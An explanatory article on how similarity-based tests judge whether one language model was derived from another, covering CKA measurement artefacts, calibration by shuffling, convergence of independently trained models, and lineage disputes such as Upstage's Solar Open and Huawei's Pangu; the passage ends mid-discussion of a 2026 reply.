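# Convergent representations in independently trained models and the reliability of lineage claims

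## What a similarity-based lineage test infers, and what can mislead it

A lineage test checks whether a developer built one AI model from another. Developers often adapt published models openly, but some do it secretly, in breach of a licence or while claiming to have built everything themselves. A passive lineage test compares properties that the two models already have, such as their internal numbers or their answers, and treats a strong resemblance as a sign of descent. Anyone can apply it to models already in circulation, because it doesn't depend on a watermark, a hidden mark that the owner planted beforehand. The difficulty is that models trained separately by different teams, on similar text and with similar designs, also come to resemble each other, which is called convergence.

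### Weights, layers and outputs

A large language model estimates which token (a word or a fragment of one) comes next in a text. Its developers choose an architecture, the arrangement of computations, and fill it with weights, often billions of them, which start as random numbers. During training, a program feeds the model text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Repeated over billions or trillions of tokens, these shifts turn the random numbers into a working model. Two training runs that use the same text and code but different random seeds start from unrelated weights.

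Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, set out what happens when a model reads a text. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The vector at a given layer is the hidden state, or representation. The final hidden state *h* then gives the output probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

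Here *W* and *b* are weights, and softmax converts any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A passive test can compare two models' weights, hidden states or outputs. To compare hidden states or outputs, the tester feeds both models the same fixed inputs, called the probe set.

Lineage, or derivation, means the transfer of weights from an old model into a new one. Several common operations do this. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new text, sometimes for a very long time. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llemma, made by training Meta's Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. Pruning deletes weights or whole layers to make a smaller model; the same team matched the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the layers of Llama 3.1-8B they came from. Merging combines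 the weights of several models, for example by averaging them.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", which passes on behaviour but not necessarily weights. Zhu and colleagues treat a student that starts from its own random weights as independent of its teacher. In practice, though, developers often distil into an existing model, and the student's lineage then runs to that model, not to the teacher. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, count distilled variants among the related members of a model family, which fits the weight-based definition only if the students began from that family's weights.

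### The missing premise

The reasoning behind a passive test goes like this:

1. Models derived from a source resemble that source.
2. These two models resemble each other.
3. So one of them derives from the other.

A close resemblance between two models does not by itself establish that they share a lineage. Influenza causes a fever, but a fever does not establish influenza, because many other illnesses cause one too. The inference also depends on the premise that unrelated models rarely resemble each other this closely.

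Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat a high score on *REEF*, a test on hidden states, as a sign that the suspect model more likely derives from the source. This inference depends on their observation that unrelated models have distinct representations. Tang and colleagues checked that observation on seven pretrained models, none derived from another, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and three Qwen models. They used debiased CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, with a correction for small samples. The pairs averaged 0.69 and the lowest scored 0.61, so a score of about 0.7 is typical of unrelated models on that probe set.

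The strength of a high score as evidence of derivation depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a score for a derived pair divided by its probability for an unrelated pair. Suppose that 95% of derived pairs score above some cutoff. If half of all unrelated pairs also score above it, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. If one unrelated pair in a thousand does, the ratio is 950. A tester who has measured only derived pairs knows only the numerator, which can be high even for a useless test. For example, a test that gave every pair a score of 1 would recognise every derived model, however heavily its makers had pruned or retrained it.

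Most similarity scores are symmetric, so even when a resemblance comes from shared weights, they don't indicate which model derives from the other. If different companies fine-tuned the two models from a common ancestor, the models share weights but neither derives from the other.

### Rival causes of a high score

A high score can come from any of the following, alone or together:

- The two models share inherited weights, which is the thing the test is meant to detect.
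- Their training data overlap. Developers draw heavily on the same public web text, and two models that learn to predict the same sentences have reason to organise them in similar ways. One conjecture, the platonic representation hypothesis, goes further and holds that capable models converge on a single picture of the world.
- Their architecture and training objective are alike. Nearly all large language models are Transformers that learn to predict the next token. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights of their seven models with fresh random numbers, debiased CKA still averaged 0.46, with no training at all.
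- One model learned from the other's outputs, or both learned from those of a third. This can happen by deliberate distillation, through purchased synthetic data, or because the web already contains a good deal of text that models wrote.
- The measure itself inflates the score. Ordinary CKA gave 0.976 for two independent sets of random vectors in Tang and colleagues' simulation, which used 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions.

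A confounder is a factor, other than the one under investigation, that can produce the same result. Every entry on this list except inherited weights is a confounder for a lineage test, and a derived model usually shares these factors with its parent too. A fine-tuned copy of Llama, for example, shares Llama's architecture and original training data as well as its weights, and all three contribute to its high similarity score. To isolate the weights' contribution, a tester needs pairs of models that share everything except inherited weights.

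The same factors come up in real disputes. In January 2026 a Korean entrepreneur accused the start-up Upstage of passing off a Chinese model as its own. Observers in ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'* urged caution, arguing that similar architectures, data and training recipes can produce high similarity, and that distillation or synthetic data can make statistical patterns overlap.

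### Degrees of relatedness

"Unrelated" covers a wide range, and the score to expect from an unrelated pair changes along it.

| Relation | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, modified | Weights, and with them architecture and original data | Llama 2 and Llemma |
| Same data, different random start | Data, architecture and recipe, but no weights | Pythia-160M and its full-seed variants |
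| Same developer | Much of the recipe and often much of the data | OLMo 1, 2 and 3 |
| Only the public web in common | Overlapping web text and a broadly similar design | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B |

The same-developer row is easy to underrate. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) measured how much each layer's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, contribute when a model reproduces memorised text. The resulting profiles had an average similarity close to 0.9 across sizes of Pythia, a suite of openly documented research models. The three OLMo generations, from the Allen Institute for AI, also resembled one another, while models from different families were less alike. The paper refers to inherited training "DNA", but the Pythia sizes are separate training runs that share a recipe.

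Pairs of models trained on the same data from different random starts are the most valuable controls, because they share nearly everything except weights. They are also rare, and they can be mislabeled. The makers of Pythia released three "weight-seed" models, supposedly Pythia-160M retrained from different random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked their saved checkpoints. At step 0 the weights did differ from Pythia-160M's, at a relative distance of about √2, as expected for two independent random matrices of equal size. At step 1 they matched Pythia-160M's exactly, as if something had reset them. To confirm that the finished models grew from those reset weights, the paper examined the embedding matrix rows for padding tokens that never occur in the training text. Training only shrinks these rows, so they keep their initial direction. In all three models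 the final rows pointed the same way as the step-1 rows, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997. Anyone who had used these models as independent controls would have measured convergence in models that in fact shared a start. The separate "full-seed" variants do have their own random weights.

A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how much a lineage claim can depend on which models are used for comparison. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) took the standard deviation of the attention weights at each layer and correlated the resulting curves between models. Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs in a twelve-model comparison fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had built its model from Qwen. But correlations within the Qwen family ran from 0.4 to 0.9, and 0.927 is only slightly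 above the top of that range. Which range is the fairer comparison depends on how closely Huawei followed a Qwen-like recipe, which outsiders do not know.

Huawei's Noah Ark Lab denied the claim and said it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* also reported Huawei's defence and noted that Alibaba owns the newspaper. The accusation remains contested, but nobody has shown it to be false.

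### Counting a test's errors

A test can fail by missing a derived model or by flagging an unrelated one. The true-positive rate is the share of derived pairs that the test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it flags, and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) treats a low false-positive rate as a test's protection against false accusations.

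*Witness Overlap* (2026) reports counts from a test that compares model outputs, evaluated on 160 derived pairs and 2,400 unrelated pairs.

| | Test flags the pair | Test does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 160 derived pairs | 146 | 14 |
| 2,400 unrelated pairs | 1 | 2,399 |

The true-positive rate is 146/160, or 91.25%, and the false-positive rate is 1/2,400, or about 0.04%. The proportion of flagged pairs that are really derived also depends on the base rate, which is the share of derived pairs among all pairs tested.

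The scores of the unrelated pairs estimate the null distribution, which is the distribution of scores a test gives when the claim of lineage is false. Raising the cutoff means the test wrongly flags fewer unrelated pairs but misses more derived ones. If the unrelated pairs used to set the cutoff had little in common, the false-positive rate will be higher than reported for unrelated pairs that have more in common.

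The reliability of a false-positive rate also depends on how many separate models were tested. The *Witness Overlap* numbers are consistent with 16 source models, each with ten descendants, and each descendant compared with the 15 sources that are not its own (160 × 15 = 2,400). If that was the design, the 2,400 comparisons come from 16 families, and ten descendants of one source will tend to give similar results when compared with the same unrelated source. One false positive in 2,400 is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of a low error rate than one in 2,400 independent trials would be.

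*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most published lineage tests apply a threshold or a trained classifier to a similarity score, with no provable limit on how often they are wrong.

### Who relies on these tests, and what a mistake costs

Model owners use lineage tests to trace leaks. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by a partner's employee. Zhu and colleagues later tested the weights and confirmed that Miqu derives from Llama 2-70B. Licence enforcers use lineage tests too. Xu and colleagues describe the 2024 case of Llama3-V, whose team released a derivative of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without attribution, then acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model. Independent auditors want to track open-weight models, which are hard to monitor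 once their weights are public. In all these settings, a missed derivation lets a violator keep the benefit, while a false positive wrongly accuses a developer who built a model independently.

Upstage is the clearest example of such harm. It was one of five teams in a South Korean programme, worth more than 200 billion won over five years, to build home-grown foundation models, which had to be trained from scratch. On January 1, 2026, Ko Seokhyeon, who runs Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. His evidence was the LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that rescale activity inside each layer. According to Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), he reported a cosine similarity of 0.989, where he expected about 0.38 from independent models.

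That unstated expectation was wrong. LayerNorm weights start near 1.0 and, by Upstage's account, stay there. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and any two lists whose entries all lie near 1 point in nearly the same direction. If the entries scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, unrelated lists score about 1 / (1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99. Upstage's chief executive said that Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE gave 99% on the same comparison. Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's mean first, came out near 0. Park's *“국가대표 AI 업스테이지 중국 표절” 주장…업스테이지 대표 “전 과정 공개” 반박* describes a rebuttal posted on GitHub that also included a control, in which an unrelated Phi model was more than 90% similar to GLM.

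Upstage held a public session, broadcast live, on January 2 and opened its training records, including loss curves that companies normally keep private. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko apologised the next day for the suddenness of his allegation. He had gone public before cross-checking because the model was a matter of national interest. By then, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, he had conceded that a similarity he found between the two models' token embeddings would follow naturally from near-identical structure and training code. The dispute lasted three days, and the government's first evaluation of the five teams, which was to eliminate one of them, opened on January 5.

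## How representation similarity is measured, and how much of a score is an artefact

Ko misinterpreted his figure of 0.989 because he was wrong about what two unrelated models score. The same problem is less obvious in tests on hidden states. Most of these tests use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives two independent sets of random numbers a score near 1 when there are few enough probe inputs.

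### Linear CKA

A tester can't compare two models' hidden states number by number. One model may use 4,096 numbers per token and the other 8,192, and even at equal width nothing ties the 17th number in one model to the 17th in the other. CKA avoids the problem by comparing inputs with each other inside each model, and only then comparing the models. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. Cortes and Mohri (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, had already used centred alignment to compare kernel matrices, which are tables of similarities between data points. The linear version, which nearly everyone uses, goes like this:

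1. Feed *n* probe inputs to the first model and take one hidden state per input, often that of the last token. Stack them as the rows of a matrix *X*, with *n* rows and *d* columns.
2. Subtract each column's mean, so that any offset common to all inputs disappears.
3. Compute the Gram matrix *K* = *XX*ᵀ. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of the hidden states for inputs *i* and *j*, which is large when the two lie in the same direction from the average.
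4. Repeat with the second model to get *Y* and *L* = *YY*ᵀ.

*K* and *L* both have *n* rows and *n* columns, however wide the models are. If we write each out as one long list of *n*² numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / ( √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ²) · √(Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²) )

Suppose each model represents an input with a single number. After centring, the first model gives three sentences the values 1, 1 and −2, and the second gives them 1, 0 and −1. The products of matching Gram entries add up to 9, and the Gram matrices have Frobenius norms 6 and 2, so CKA is 9 / (6 × 2) = 0.75. In both models, the first and third sentences are at opposite ends, but the second sentence has the same value as the first in one model and falls halfway between the first and third in the other.

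The numerator also equals the sum of the squared dot products between every column of *X* and every column of *Y*. Squares can't be negative, so CKA, which is at most 1, can't fall below 0, and accidental correlations between columns add up instead of cancelling.

CKA doesn't change if we rotate either model's hidden space. Rotation replaces *X* with *XU*, where *UU*ᵀ is the identity matrix, so *XUU*ᵀ*X*ᵀ equals *XX*ᵀ. Reordering the hidden dimensions is a special case of rotation. A measure that rotation doesn't change is basis-invariant. Cosine similarity between raw hidden states is basis-dependent, since reordering one model's dimensions would change it. CKA also doesn't change if we multiply all of a model's hidden states by one constant, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

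Lineage testers want basis invariance because a thief can reorder a stolen model's hidden dimensions and adjust the weights to match without changing any output. Tang and colleagues count this among the easiest ways to evade a test. CKA also works when the suspect model has fewer dimensions than the source, as it may after pruning.

Some older similarity measures stay the same under any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately avoided this property. They proved that a measure with it can't tell representations apart once there are at least as many dimensions as inputs. With 200 probe inputs and several thousand dimensions, such a measure would give every pair of models the same score.

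"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" recommends CKA mainly because it can match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts, where earlier measures failed. This is a drawback for a lineage test, which should give such pairs of networks low scores.

### Why random numbers score 0.976

Suppose *X* and *Y* are *n* × *d* matrices filled with independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Such data are isotropic, meaning that they spread equally in every direction. *X* and *Y* are unrelated, so their similarity score should ideally be 0.

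Each diagonal entry of *K* is the dot product of an input with itself, a sum of *d* squares that average 1, so it is about *d*. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of *d* products with random signs, which averages 0 and has a typical size of √*d*. For *d* = 8,192, the diagonal entries are around 8,192 and the others are typically around 90 in magnitude.

In the numerator of CKA, the *n* diagonal entries contribute about *n* × *d* × *d*, while the off-diagonal products roughly cancel. In the denominator, the squared length of *K* is about *nd*² from the diagonal plus *n*²*d* from everything else, which is *nd*(*n* + *d*). The same goes for *L*. So

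CKA ≈ *nd*² / *nd*(*n* + *d*) = *d* / (*n* + *d*)

For *n* = 200 and *d* = 8,192, this gives 8,192 / 8,392 = 0.976, which matches the value Tang and colleagues measured in their simulation. Lowering the score of unrelated data to 0.05 at this width would take about 156,000 inputs, while REEF uses 200.

When the widths differ, the same reasoning gives 1 / √((1 + *n*/*d*₁)(1 + *n*/*d*₂)). Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote a nearly identical formula from earlier statistical work. They also compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. By the formula, the score should rise from about 0.07 to about 0.71 over that range, even though the matrices are unrelated.

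### Removing the diagonal

In high dimensions, both Gram matrices of random data are close to *d* times the identity matrix, so they point in almost the same direction. But a diagonal entry only reflects that an input resembles itself, which is true in every model. The off-diagonal entries contain all the information about how a model arranges different inputs relative to one another.

The standard correction uses an estimator by Le Song and colleagues for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of statistical dependence that forms the numerator of CKA. Let *K̃* and *L̃* be the Gram matrices before centring, with their diagonals set to zero. Let *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ be the sums of row *i* in each, and *R* and *S* the sums of all their entries. Then

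HSICᵤ(*K*, *L*) = [ Σ *K̃*ᵢⱼ*L̃*ᵢⱼ + *RS* / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2 Σ *r*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / (*n* − 2) ] / ( *n*(*n* − 3) )

The sum of *K̃*ᵢⱼ*L̃*ᵢⱼ measures agreement only over pairs of different inputs. The terms with row and matrix totals centre the matrices without reintroducing the diagonal. Debiased CKA is HSICᵤ(*K*, *L*) divided by √(HSICᵤ(*K*, *K*) · HSICᵤ(*L*, *L*)). Accidental agreements can now cancel, so the score can fall slightly below zero. On Tang and colleagues' random data, debiasing lowered the score from 0.976 to 0.001.

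Murphy and colleagues found the same fault in real measurements. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 pictures, then shuffled the scans so that each picture was paired with the scan for a different one. Ordinary CKA barely changed, so most of the score did not depend on which picture people were looking at. Debiased CKA fell to zero after the shuffle, and with the correct pairing it was positive in some brain regions.

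The debiased score also underestimates similarity when the tester reads only a sample of each system's units, as *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows. This is a serious problem in neuroscience, where electrodes record a small fraction of the cells. It matters less for open-weight models, where a tester can read every hidden dimension, but it would affect a test that saves storage by keeping a random subset of them.

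### The size of the artefact in real hidden states

Hidden states in a trained model are far from isotropic. A few directions carry most of the variation, and the rest carry little. Chun and colleagues measure the effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio:

γ = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the *i*th principal direction. γ ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to *d*, when it is spread evenly over *d* directions. With uneven variances, the derivation above gives γ in place of *d*, so two unrelated representations score roughly γ / (*n* + γ). On 200 inputs, a model with 8,192 dimensions but a γ of 50 would have a floor of 0.2, not the 0.976 obtained using *d*.

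Tang and colleagues' measurements on real models fit this picture. They took the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven model families, ran 200 questions through each, and compared the hidden states of the last token at layer 18. Debiasing changed the averages as follows:

| Pairs | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Different families | 0.718 | 0.646 |

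If the true similarity is *s*, a floor of *f* raises the ordinary score to roughly *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*, closing a fraction *f* of the gap between *s* and 1. Solving for *f* gives about 0.20 from the different-family row and 0.21 from the same-family row, which corresponds to about 50 effective dimensions. This is a rough calculation on averages, but the agreement between the rows suggests that the formula describes the inflation fairly well.

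Debiasing lowered the score for unrelated models from 0.718 to 0.646, so only about a tenth of the original score was an estimation artefact. Most of a high score on real models therefore needs some other explanation. Debiasing did help to separate the groups, widening the gap between them from 0.125 to 0.155.

Part of that explanation is the inputs themselves. If two pictures are nearly identical pixel by pixel, almost any network will give them similar activations in its early layers, whether or not it has learned anything. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with ResNet-18, an image classifier. The researchers made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight and compared their first layers on 20 images, which gave a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a fine-tuned copy scored lower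 on the same comparison, at 0.95.

Cui and colleagues then used linear regression to predict each Gram matrix from the similarities among the raw images, and subtracted the prediction. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair's to 0.72, so the fine-tuned pair scored higher, as expected. Because they used 20 images and the ordinary estimator, some of the original 0.99 must have come from the diagonal. But the diagonal can't explain the average of 0.46 that Tang and colleagues found for language models with random weights, because that score was already debiased.

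### Counting shared neighbours

Mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour overlap starts from a simpler question, which is whether two models agree about which inputs are close to which. For each input *i*, the tester lists its *k* closest neighbours among the other probe inputs in the first model, *N*ₓ(*i*), and does the same in the second model, *N*ᵧ(*i*). The score is the average share of neighbours that the lists have in common:

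mKNN = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*

If *k* is 10 and the two neighbour lists for an input share six entries, that input contributes 0.6. Rotating, reordering or uniformly scaling the hidden states doesn't change the ranking of distances, so the measure is basis-invariant like CKA. It depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far away they are.

The chance level is easy to work out. For unrelated representations, the second model's list is a random choice of *k* inputs from the *n* − 1 available, so each neighbour on the first list has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of appearing on it. The expected overlap is therefore *k*/(*n* − 1). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove this formally. Model width does not appear in the formula, and the difference from ordinary CKA on isotropic random data is large:

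| Probe inputs | Chance CKA, 8,192 dimensions | Chance neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.976 | 0.050 |
| 1,024 | 0.889 | 0.010 |
| 8,192 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.076 | 0.0001 |

The tester can choose *k* and *n* and keep them the same for every pair of models, but can't choose a model's width. A large *k* does raise the chance level, for example to 0.10 when *k* is 100 and there are 1,000 inputs. Scores on this measure can't be compared with CKA scores, because an overlap of 0.2 on 1,024 inputs with *k* = 10 is about twenty times the chance level, while an ordinary CKA of 0.2 could be entirely an artefact.

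### Width and depth

Gröger and colleagues describe two measurement artefacts, the width confounder and the depth confounder, that make larger models look more alike than smaller ones.

The width confounder is the *d*/(*n* + *d*) effect. With a fixed probe set, the floor rises as models get wider, so a score of 0.7 means something different for a small pair than for a large pair. The effect persists even when the models really do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that ordinary CKA between two representations with a fixed, partial relationship tends to 1 as the width grows. They also tested families of image models that differ mainly in width, using the same 1,024 images throughout, and found that the score shuffled data could reach by chance rose with the combined width of the pair (correlation 0.88).

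The depth confounder comes from searching over layers. A tester often doesn't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, especially if someone has pruned layers out, so the natural approach is to compare every pair of layers across the two models and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, and the highest of 1,024 scores will be well above their average even if every score is noise. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the maximum would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. For two 128-layer models, which have 16,384 pairs, it would be about 4.

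Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the scores aren't independent and the real inflation is smaller than this, but it still grows with the number of layer pairs. In a simulation with independent random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the maximum CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Deeper models are usually wider too, and both depth and width inflate the score.

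### Calibration by shuffling

Debiased CKA repairs one measure and does nothing about the search over layers. Gröger and colleagues propose a method that works for any bounded similarity score. The tester deliberately breaks the link between the two models' inputs, sees what scores come out, and treats those as the zero point. For a single pair of layers the steps are:

1. Compute the ordinary score *s* between *X* and *Y*.
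2. Shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that the first model's hidden state for one question is paired with the second model's hidden state for some other question. Compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Put the original score and the shuffled scores in order and pick a threshold τ near the top. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
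5. Compute the p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as *s*, divided by the number of shuffles plus one.
6. Rescale the score to (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), and set it to 0 if the result is negative.

Shuffling removes the correspondence between inputs but doesn't change either model's hidden states, so their widths and effective dimensions stay the same. The shuffled scores therefore contain the same inflation as the original score, and subtracting them removes it while leaving a perfect score of 1 unchanged.

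Steps 4 and 6 also explain why Gröger and colleagues found that this method and debiasing give similar answers for CKA. If the floor *f* raises a true similarity *s* to *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*, then subtracting *f* and dividing by 1 − *f* recovers *s*. For example, with a threshold of 0.21, Tang and colleagues' ordinary score of 0.718 would become 0.508 / 0.79 = 0.64, close to their debiased value of 0.646.

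To correct for depth, the tester applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recomputes the score for every layer pair, and records the maximum. Repeating this 200 times shows how high the maximum goes by chance, and the tester compares the observed maximum with that. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result brings the inflation back, as Gröger and colleagues confirmed in the same simulation.

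The method guarantees a false-alarm rate no higher than the chosen significance level if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis any pairing is as likely as any other. A probe set with clusters, such as ten paraphrases of each question, violates this, so the tester has to shuffle in a way that respects the clusters, for instance by moving each group of paraphrases as a block. On a single older graphics card, 200 shuffles added only about 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA. When Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to image and language models, CKA's tendency to rise with model size mostly disappeared, but neighbour overlap still rose.

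### Why this is the wrong baseline for lineage

Shuffled data represent two models with nothing in common beyond the shape of each one's hidden states. A low p-value is evidence against that, but nobody in a lineage dispute believes it, because any two competent language models will put a question about French geography closer to one about Spanish geography than to one about tax law. Shuffling the inputs removes this agreement, so the real score is far above the shuffled ones whether or not the models share any weights.

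Gröger and colleagues compared image models with language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions, giving 204 pairs. Neither model in any pair was derived from the other, yet the similarity was significant at the 5% level for all 204 pairs. Most reached a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. A lineage test that used these p-values with a 5% threshold would flag every pair as related.

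Shuffling therefore gives the wrong denominator for the likelihood ratio, which needs the scores of independently trained models. Cui and colleagues instead used the scores of pairs of random networks as a baseline, but this has the same weakness, because trained models from unrelated families easily score higher.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had a debiased CKA of 0.774 in Tang and colleagues' comparison of unrelated models, and another unrelated pair scored 0.798. Shuffled inputs would give about 0, so a score far above that baseline doesn't by itself show that two models are connected.

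## How far the internal geometry of unrelated models converges

To interpret a debiased CKA of 0.774 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a tester needs to know how alike unrelated models usually are, and whether they become more alike as they improve. If they do, a cutoff that worked on last year's models will flag too many of this year's as related. Researchers have debated whether models converge since 2024, mostly by comparing language models with image models. Nobody suspects that a language model was derived from an image classifier, so any similarity between the two must come from training or from the measure. Lineage disputes involve pairs of language models, for which there is less evidence.

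### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjectured that neural networks with different objectives, training data and kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only through shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either would recover the world that produced them.

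Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one description. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Under mild conditions, the best such learner gives two items *a* and *b* the dot product

log [ P(*a* near *b*) / P(*a*) ] + constant

If lightning turns up near thunder eight times as often as it turns up in general, a contrastive learner gives the two a dot product of log 8 plus a constant. If pictures and descriptions both match events one to one, these ratios are the same for both, so an image learner and a text learner end up with the same table of dot products, and the CKA between them would be 1. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only under this one-to-one condition, and real captions leave things out.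 The argument also covers only contrastive learners, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token.

The experiments support a weaker claim. One compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places, using neighbour overlap with *k* = 10. The models were grouped by how many of 19 image-recognition tasks each could solve, and those that solved more were more like one another. The collection included 49 small networks, many trained on synthetic images, and one network with random weights, so unusual training data may explain some of the contrast between strong and weak models.

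The other experiment compared image models with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The team took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave each picture to the image model and its caption to the language model. They averaged the language model's hidden states over the caption's tokens, computed neighbour overlap for every pair of layers, and kept the highest score. Overlap with the image models rose roughly linearly with how well the language models predicted text. When the team used only the last token's hidden state, they found no strong signal.

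The highest overlap was 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, against 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

Similarity between models can rise with capability and still be low. If overlap rose from 0.05 to 0.16 in perfect step with capability, the correlation would be 1, but the best models would still disagree about 84% of neighbours. Similarity can also be high without any trend, as in a group of weak and strong models that all scored 0.8 with each other. The level of similarity determines how many unrelated pairs a lineage test flags today, and the trend determines how soon its cutoff goes out of date. The 2024 evidence is mainly about the trend and includes no scores for pairs of language models.

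The trend also depended on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the picture-and-caption experiment with 12 language models and 17 image models, then applied their shuffling correction for width and depth. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the image models.

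| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (how closely one set of points fits another after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes row uses only four of the image models because the calculation takes a lot of compute. The first three measures are global, meaning they depend on the distances between all inputs, including very dissimilar ones. Their trends shrink a lot, although 0.45 is still a moderate correlation. The trend for neighbour overlap, a local measure, hardly changes.

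Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models match in how close neighbouring inputs are, or only in which inputs are neighbours. They used a version of CKA with a narrow kernel, which counts only inputs that lie very close together. Raw scores were near 1.0 but fell to about 0 after calibration, and most model pairs scored no higher than chance. They therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They found a similar pattern between language models and video models, though only the larger video models showed a clear rise in neighbour overlap.

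### The October 2026 reply

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. Their argument starts from the score that CKA gives to shuffled inputs, which on average is exactly

√(γ₁γ₂) / (*n* − 1)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the two layers' effective numbers of dimensions (participation ratios), measured on the *n* probe inputs. The floor can therefore be much higher in some layers than in others. When a tester takes the maximum over all layer pairs, the shuffled maximum tends to come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, while the real maximum may come from layers with a lower floor.

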